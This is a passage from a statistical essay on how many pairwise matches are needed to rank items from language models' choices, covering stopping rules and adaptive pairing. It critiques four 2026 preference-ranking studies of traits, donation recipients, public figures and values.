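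Significance tests have the same problem. When two characters are equal, a single test at the 5% level gives a false leader in 5% of studies. If the researcher tests repeatedly as matches accumulate and stops at the first significant result, that share rises to 14% with five equally spaced tests, 19% with ten and 25% with 20. If the researcher keeps testing with no limit on the number of matches, a false leader will eventually appear.

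Waiting until the list stops changing is an unreliable way to decide when to stop, because each new list includes all the earlier matches and so resembles the last one even if both are wrong. Raising m from 50 to 55, for example, typically changes a gap by less than a third of its standard error.

Under a sound stopping rule, the researcher chooses the threshold and when to check the results before the first query. For Holmes and Ahab, the researcher could plan 400 matches in five batches of 80, with each batch covering all 20 wordings in both presentation orders, and check the results after each batch. Requiring a lead of 2.41 standard errors at every check, instead of 1.96, keeps the overall chance of wrongly declaring a leader at 5%. Holmes would need to be ahead by 51 to 29 at the first check, or by 225 to 175 at the last. A single test after 400 matches would require 220 to 180, so the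 option of stopping early raises the winning score at 400 matches by only five. If neither character has reached the threshold by then, the researcher reports the pair as unresolved.

These thresholds apply to new wordings only if the standard error comes from resampling whole wordings. A study that stops early also tends to exaggerate the preference. If Holmes's true win probability is 55% and the study ends at the first check, his recorded share of wins is at least 64%.

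The researcher can also stop on precision, adding batches until the standard error of the relevant gap falls below 0.12, whichever character is leading. Since the standard error depends very little on which character is ahead, a lucky run of results has almost no effect on when the researcher stops.

*Pairwise Comparison Tools for Large Language Model-Based Writing Evaluation* describes software with a stopping rule of this general kind.

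In the manual *Pairwise Comparison Tools for Large Language Model-Based Writing Evaluation* (2026), the program refits the strengths after a set number of new comparisons and stops only if several conditions all hold. In one example, it refits after every 20 comparisons. The estimated reliability must be at least 0.92, and both the strengths and the ranks must correlate at 0.97 or more with those from two refits earlier. Other conditions check that the fitting procedure worked.

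Fixing these thresholds in advance removes the temptation to stop at a convenient moment, but they suit scores better than ranks. In the cast with neighbours 0.2 apart, a round robin would reach a reliability of 0.92 after about 490 matches. The strengths would then correlate above 0.99 with those from 40 matches earlier, but about a third of the neighbouring pairs would still be in the wrong order. For a claim about the top five, the stopping rule should use the gap in strength between fifth and sixth place.

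### Spending matches on close pairs

Adaptive pairing uses the results so far to choose the next pair. The same software first links all the items in a chain, then favours pairs with a high p(1 − p), where p is the current estimate of the win probability. This steers matches towards characters of similar strength. The software also reserves some comparisons for items further apart, which keeps the parts of the list connected.

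Better pairing can save only a modest share of the matches needed to rank the whole list. In a round robin of the invented cast, p(1 − p) averages 0.16 per match. Its maximum is 0.25, so perfect pairing would raise the information per match by at most 55%.

The saving is much larger when the claim concerns only part of the list. To find the strongest character, the researcher can run a second round robin among the pilot's top five. Ten pairs with 160 new matches each take 1,600 queries. The pilot's 1,900 bring the total to 3,500, less than a quarter of the 15,200 in the table, for the same 95% chance of being right. The strongest character would almost never miss the pilot's top five, because it leads the sixth by 1.0. The final order should use only the new matches, since some of the five may have qualified by luck.

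An extreme case shows why adaptive pairing can inflate scale separation reliability. If a model picks at random, all 20 characters are equal, but ten still win in the first round and ten lose. If each group then plays only within itself, no later match can reveal that the first round was luck. The first-round winners have won every match between the two groups, so a Bradley–Terry fit would place the groups infinitely far apart. Real programs mix the groups more than this, but a lucky character still meets mostly other lucky characters, and losing to them lowers its estimated strength only a little.

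Kinnear and colleagues found a difference in the direction this predicts. Scale separation reliability averaged 0.92 in the 19 adaptive sessions, all with fewer than 52 comparisons per item, and 0.85 in the 32 non-adaptive sessions below the same limit. The sessions also differed in their items and judges, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is inflation. Kinnear and colleagues cite Bramley and Vitello (2018) as showing that adaptive pairing inflates the statistic, and they left the adaptive sessions out of their main analysis.

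Splitting the matches of one adaptive study into halves is not a safe way to estimate reliability, because results in one half helped to choose the pairs in the other. Separate runs that each start without earlier results, as in Jee and Shaw's ranking of films, avoid this problem. A researcher can also estimate reliability from an extra set of randomly paired matches.

### A test with publication preferences

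In *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences*, Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues (2026) used adaptive pairing to learn where 3,510 US university faculty members would most like to publish. Each person chose a set of journals and conferences, then compared them two at a time, making 46 comparisons on average.

The first round paired the venues at random. The second round compared undefeated venues with each other until only one remained, and did the same for venues that had never won. Any venue with fewer than three comparisons was then compared with the venue closest to it in a provisional ranking. Giving each of 20 venues three comparisons could take as few as 30 of the 190 possible pairs.

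About 300 people continued until they had judged every pair, so Van Buskirk and colleagues could test the pairing method on their data. They fitted rankings to the first part of each person's comparisons, in the adaptive order the program had chosen, and compared these with the ranking from the full set. They then shuffled the same comparisons ten times to imitate random pairing. Rankings from the adaptive order approached the full ranking after fewer comparisons and better predicted the comparisons not yet used.

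The prediction result probably overstates the method's advantage. An adaptive program asks about close pairs early, so the comparisons left over tend to be lopsided and easy to predict, while a shuffled order leaves a representative mix. The method's faster convergence on the final ranking is better evidence, although it comes from people patient enough to judge every pair.

These people were also far more consistent than a sampled language model is likely to be on close pairs. Only 3.3% of comparisons in the survey contradicted the person's own fitted ranking, though this is partly because the ranking was fitted to those same comparisons. A well-chosen question can replace many others when answers contain little noise, because ranking is then close to sorting. But if a character beats its neighbour only 55% of the time, one answer is little help in choosing which pair to compare next. That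 may be why Sato found almost no gain from adaptive pairing when a language model supplied the choices.

To check which venues appear in contradictory choices, Van Buskirk and colleagues also fed random answers through their pairing program, keeping each person's venues and number of comparisons the same. On a scale where 1 is the person's favourite, the higher-ranked venue in a contradiction averaged 0.51 in the real data and 0.60 under random answers. Real contradictions therefore involved less-preferred venues than the pairing method alone would produce.

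A researcher who ranks characters adaptively can run the same check without querying the language model, by feeding coin flips to the pairing program in place of the model's choices. If the coin flips yield a reliability of 0.7, a reliability of 0.8 from the model is much weaker evidence of a stable order than it appears.

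## What the match counts of published rankings can support

Four projects from 2026 used language models' choices to rank traits, values, people or organisations. One matched every pair five times, while another left more than 99% of its pairs unmatched.

Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, ranked 144 personality traits, such as "poetic" and "methodical". A system prompt told the tested model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and a second model judged from the reply which trait it had chosen. They took the method and the list of traits from *Open Character Training* (Maiya and colleagues, 2025).

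In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two possible donation recipients had the more positive impact on the world. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) ranks people, companies and countries with questions such as whose growing influence the model would welcome more.

Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, ranked 3,302 values, such as "copyright respect" and "dramatic craft". They used an existing set of questions that each bring two values into conflict, and an automatic grader scored how strongly each reply expressed the two values.

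| Study | Items | Matches per pair | Wordings | Presentation order | Score | Reported check or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | People, companies, countries | 2 per question | 4, 3 and 2 different questions | Both, once each | Bradley–Terry on the Elo scale | Confidence intervals |
| Krishna and colleagues | 144 traits | About 1 on average | One instruction | One per match | Elo | Spread of ranks across nine models |
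| Slama and colleagues | 72 entities | 5 | One | 3 matches in one order, 2 in the other | Elo in a single batch | Agreement with rankings written as a list |
| Hua and colleagues | 3,302 values | 0.008 on average | A new question for each match | A bias term for questions that favour one value | Bradley–Terry | Accuracy on held-out matches |

### How one match per pair can be enough

The number of matches per pair is a poor guide to precision when studies rank different numbers of items. Krishna and colleagues ran 10,256 matches per model on 144 traits, which form 10,296 pairs, so each pair was compared about once on average, but each trait was in about 142 matches. In the invented study of 20 characters, ten matches per pair put each character in 190 matches, which is not many more. Blumer and colleagues' ring ranked its items poorly despite 100 matches per pair, because each item was compared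 with only two others.

Neighbours are harder to tell apart in the studies that rank more items, because the items are closer together. The table below assumes that the strengths in each study are evenly spaced over the same range as in the invented cast, 3.8 log-odds from first to last, and that the researcher fits a Bradley–Terry model. The figures are calculated for the middle of each list. The dashboard's row assumes a board of 100 people and a single question.

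| Study | Matches per item | Standard error of a gap | Chance that two neighbours swap | Places apart to settle one pair chosen in advance | Places apart to settle all pairs at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 characters, m = 10 | 190 | 0.23 | 19% | 3 | 5 |
| Slama and colleagues | 355 | 0.17 | 38% | 7 | 14 |
| Phan and colleagues, if 100 people | 198 | 0.23 | 43% | 12 | 26 |
| Krishna and colleagues | 142 | 0.27 | 46% | 20 | 45 |

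With 144 traits and one match per pair, the order of two neighbouring traits is close to chance. But a trait a quarter of the way down the list scores 1.9 log-odds higher than one three quarters of the way down, a gap of seven standard errors, so one match per pair is more than enough to order those two. Ordering two neighbours correctly with 95% probability would take about 275 matches for every pair of traits, or 2.8 million queries for each model.

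### Personality traits

Krishna and colleagues describe the traits as "randomly provided", which fits two designs. If the program never repeated a pair, it compared nearly all pairs exactly once. If it drew each pair independently, about 37% of pairs were never compared, another 37% were compared once and the rest were compared more often. Every model has the same total of 10,256, so lost replies probably don't explain the 40 missing pairs. The ranking is almost equally precise under either design, because each trait is compared with a wide mix of others.

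The scoring method could matter more. Under the assumptions above, a trait in the middle of the list would have a standard error of about 33 Elo points with a Bradley–Terry fit and about 53 with match-by-match updates at k = 32. Krishna and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can refit the strengths with Bradley–Terry and avoid the extra noise.

Their broadest claim is that all the models prefer traits suited to an assistant, such as "structured" and "precise", to creative ones such as "poetic" and "playful". The design supports this well. For GPT-5.1, creative traits average 757 points, 243 below the neutral score of 1,000. The difference between the averages of two groups of six traits would have a standard error of only about 20 points with Bradley–Terry, or 30 with the Elo updates.

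The differences between models also look real. The rank correlation between two models averaged 0.763 and ranged from 0.636 for Qwen 3 and Trinity to 0.906 for Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1. By calculation, two runs of the same model would correlate with each other at about 0.97 if scored with Bradley–Terry, or 0.93 if scored with Elo updates. This correlation would be lower for models with a narrower spread of strengths, so part of the disagreement between Qwen 3 and Trinity may be noise.

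Changes in a single trait's rank need more care. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, "poetic" fell from 29th to 124th place, "patient" rose from 79th to 17th, and "structured" rose from 9th to 1st. If the strengths follow a bell curve with the pilot's standard deviation of 1.15, a trait in the middle of the list is typically about ten places from its true rank, and the difference between two models' ranks has a standard error of about 14 places. A reader looking for the largest changes among 144 traits should therefore ignore any smaller than about 50 places in the crowded middle.

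"Poetic" and "patient" both pass that test. With Elo updates at k = 32, the limit rises to nearly 80 places, and only "poetic" moved further than that. This limit is strict for "patient", which ended near the top, where ranks are steadier. The rise of "structured" is only suggestive. Traits near the top are typically two or three places from their true rank, so its move of eight places is a little more than two standard errors, and one of the 144 traits could move that far by chance.

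Krishna and colleagues also found that models agree most about the top and bottom of the list. The standard deviation of a trait's rank across the nine models averaged 9.2 places at the top, 22.5 in the middle and 15.7 at the bottom. They conclude that the middle traits form a model's personality.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if models disagreed by the same number of log-odds about every trait, their ranks would differ most in the middle, because a small change in strength there moves a trait past many others. Also, a trait can average close to first place only if every model ranks it high. Sampling noise probably explains just under a fifth of the variance in the middle, so most of the disagreement is real. Comparing strengths instead of ranks would better test which traits the models disagree about most.

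The study has some useful safeguards. It infers the tested model's choice from its behaviour instead of asking the model to describe itself. The judge, GLM-4.5 Air, is a base model, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Krishna and colleagues left the assistant versions of GLM out of the ranking because judges can favour related models. They acknowledge that the judge may still be biased. For example, if it detects "structured" in a short reply more easily than "patient", "structured" will win too often, however many matches the study runs.

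### People, companies and countries

The Center for AI Safety's dashboard follows the approach of Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* and covers models such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. In each match, the model gives a brief reason and then picks one of two names. Every pair meets twice per question, once in each order. Over all questions, a pair of people meets eight times, a pair of companies six and a pair of countries four.

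If all names are equally strong, two matches per pair give a standard error of 2/√n for the gap between two names, where n is the number of names on the board. The standard error is 0.28 log-odds for 50 names and 0.20 for 100. Combining the four questions about people would halve these figures, but the smaller errors would apply only to those exact four questions.

The questions differ in meaning. On the board for people, they ask whom the model would work for and support, whose growing influence it would welcome, whom it trusts to do the right thing, and whom it cares about more. A model could reasonably trust one person and care more about another. The dashboard gives each person's rank under each question, and these ranks are easier to interpret than an average over the four.

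Matching each pair twice, in opposite orders, cancels a constant advantage for the first position but leaves the result of any one pair very uncertain. If every pair on a board of 100 people were evenly matched, with two matches on each of four questions, about 39 of the 4,950 pairs would end 8–0 by chance. The dashboard's selected head-to-head comparisons are therefore best treated as illustrations and the full ranking as the evidence.

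The published files record which name came first and which won, so a reader can partly separate order effects from sampling noise in pairs that split 1–1. In each split pair, the model chose either the first name both times or the second name both times. Sampling noise alone would make the two outcomes equally common. A large excess of one indicates an order effect, although this count would not reveal an effect that favours the first position in some pairs and the second in others.

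The dashboard drops refusals. When Slama and colleagues asked five models for donation advice, refusals were related to preference. Every model needed more attempts to give a valid answer for entities lower in the preference ranking, with rank correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. If the same happens on the dashboard, strengths near the bottom of a board are estimated from fewer matches and should have wider intervals.

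The dashboard's confidence intervals make it more useful than a bare list, though they may not cover the effect of asking a different question. The design is best suited to claims such as "under this question, model X ranks this person far higher than model Y does". The difference between two models' gaps has a standard error √2 times that of a single gap, so with 100 people it is about 0.28 log-odds, or 49 Elo points. The design can't support a claim that the person in 12th place is preferred to the one in 13th.

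The website also has a Pokémon board, the closest of these rankings to one of fictional characters. The published method lists the questions only for people, companies and countries, so readers can't yet tell how many wordings the Pokémon ranking used.

### Possible recipients of donations

Slama and colleagues used the strongest of the four designs for ordering individual items. They matched all 2,556 pairs of 72 entities five times each at temperature 1, which took 12,780 valid answers per model and gave each entity 355 matches. Under the assumptions in the table, this design can usually separate entities at least seven places apart if the researcher chose the pair in advance.

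Their Elo scores avoid the problem of match order. For each of the five repetitions, every entity starts at 1,500 points, and the program makes one update at the end:

score = 1500 + 32 × (actual wins − expected wins)

All entities start with the same score, so the expected number of wins is half the matches played, or 35.5 out of 71. The score is therefore a win count on another scale. An entity that wins 60% of its matches gets 1,727 points, which is 227 above the average. On the chess scale its lead would be 70, so the chess formula would give the wrong win probabilities for these scores.

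Because five matches can't be split equally between two presentation orders, each pair appeared three times in its original order and twice in reverse. If the program took its pairs from a fixed list, the first entity on the list would be shown first in 60% of its matches and the last entity in only 40%. Suppose the model, given two equal entities, picks the one shown first 60% of the time. The first entity on the list would then be expected to win 52% of its matches and the last 48%, a false gap of about 0.16 log-odds, or roughly one standard error. A sixth match per pair, in reverse order, would remove this gap.

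To check the ranking, Slama and colleagues had each model write a complete ranking of 36 of the entities five times, presenting them in a new random order each time. These lists had a rank correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 with the pairwise results in all five models. This is strong evidence for the general order, since the two methods share few weaknesses. Still, at a correlation of 0.91, an entity's position typically differs by about four places between the two rankings.

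They also asked the models to sort the same entities alphabetically. The pairwise and direct rankings then agreed almost perfectly, with correlations of at least 0.999, so the models could follow both sets of instructions. Alphabetical order had almost no correlation with the preference rankings (0.06 to 0.09), so the models were not simply ranking alphabetically when asked for preferences. That would have been the most obvious arbitrary rule to use, similar to the numerical order that Blumer and colleagues found under one wording.

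Slama and colleagues used only one wording for the main preference question, but a later test partly checks whether the question's wording mattered. They asked which entity a user should donate lottery winnings to, again with five matches per pair. The donation ranking correlated with the preference ranking at 0.94 to 0.98. In a list of 72, a correlation of 0.94 corresponds to a typical difference of about seven places, and 0.98 to about four. Under the same assumptions, sampling noise alone would give a correlation of about 0.99, so the change of question probably accounts for much of the disagreement between the rankings.

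The ranking was mainly meant to predict other behaviour, which doesn't require neighbouring ranks to be correct. In a true-or-false reading test, the models were told that correct answers would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred. In one of them, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5% between the least and most preferred. A third model was less accurate for entities it preferred, but the effect was significant on only one of the two sets of questions. Two more showed no clear effect.

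For more complex tasks, Slama and colleagues compared only each model's top five entities with its bottom five. They found no significant effect, but say the test could have missed a small one. This was a sensible way to use an uncertain ranking, because a mistake about which entity belongs in fifth place hardly changes the contrast between the groups.

### Thousands of values from sparse data

Hua and colleagues had 43,960 questions for 3,302 values. Each question involves two values, so each value appears in about 27 questions on average. The values form more than 5.4 million pairs, and the questions cover at most 0.8% of them.

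Even when two values are similar in strength, 27 matches each leave a standard error of about 0.55 log-odds, or 95 Elo points, in the estimated gap between them. If strengths were spread as they were in the pilot, a value in the middle of the list would typically be about 500 places from its true rank. Exact ranks near the middle are therefore almost meaningless, but a value near the top is still very likely to belong above one near the bottom.

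To test the ranking, they fitted it to a random 90% of the matches and used the strengths to predict the remaining 10%, repeating this 50 times. Accuracy varied greatly between models:

| Model | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o3 | 62.6% |
| o4-mini | 62.4% |

Chance is 50%, so the ranking carries some information for every model. But held-out accuracy doesn't directly measure how stable an order is. In a cast whose strengths are as spread out as the pilot's, someone who knew every true strength could predict only about 75% of single matches, because many are close to even. Strengths estimated from 27 matches per character would predict about 72%. A model with 63% accuracy may have weak preferences that fit a single scale well, or strong ones that change from question to question. Repeating some questions would help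 distinguish these two cases.

Many of the questions were also written to favour one of the two values, and Hua and colleagues included a bias term in the fit to adjust for this. In one, a volunteer on a cold case asks how to recover deleted files, which puts "legal justice" against "experience sharing". The reply depends on the details of the case as well as on the two values, so a value with only 27 appearances may rank where it does because of a few unusual cases. Hua and colleagues reduced this risk in their list of the highest-ranked undesirable values by including only those with roughly 30 comparisons or more.

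The negative correlation between Claude's and Grok's value rankings is safer than it might seem from the match counts. Independent sampling noise pulls correlations towards zero, so it would tend to hide a negative correlation rather than create one.

Hua and colleagues also tested whether the rankings predicted behaviour in longer conversations. An automated auditor talked with four models and scored how strongly they expressed each value in 20 pairs, with four conversations per pair. The predicted value scored higher more often than chance, though less reliably for GPT-4.1-mini. The values' strengths were closer together in that model's ranking, where "dramatic craft" led "narrative restraint" by only 1.73 log-odds, compared with 7.10 for Grok-4.

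This test used pairs for which the ranking predicted a strong preference, so it supports large contrasts and leaves close ones untested. Hua, who describes the work as an interim note, similarly concludes that a large difference in strength probably carries over to many situations if the model's held-out accuracy is also decent. In a separate experiment, rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's favourite values did not reduce refusals overall.

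Merging similar values would improve precision without any new questions, but the ranking could no longer distinguish the merged values. Hua and colleagues tried light merging, which reduced the list to 2,940 values and raises the average to only 30 appearances. With about 460 broader values, each would appear 190 times, as often as a character in the invented study at m = 10.

### Learning about m from data that already exist

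None of the four studies varied the number of matches per pair to see how the ranking changed. Sato did something similar with columns of a data table, and Yagubyan did it for verdicts on single pairs, but neither ranked characters.

The data collected by Slama and colleagues could provide such a test for entities. Each of the five repetitions contains every pair once, so a researcher could rank the entities from one repetition, then from two, and compare each result with a ranking from the repetitions left out. The comparison should balance presentation orders where possible, since three of the repetitions share one order. If the strengths are evenly spaced over 3.8 log-odds and Bradley–Terry holds, independent runs should give approximately these results:

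| Matches per pair | Correlation between the strengths from two runs | Chance that two neighbours in the middle swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 33% |
| 50 | above 0.99 | 16% |

If the correlation at one match per pair is lower than predicted, that suggests the entities are closer together than assumed. If it then does not rise as the researcher adds repetitions, something other than independent sampling noise is limiting it, such as a change in the model between repetitions.
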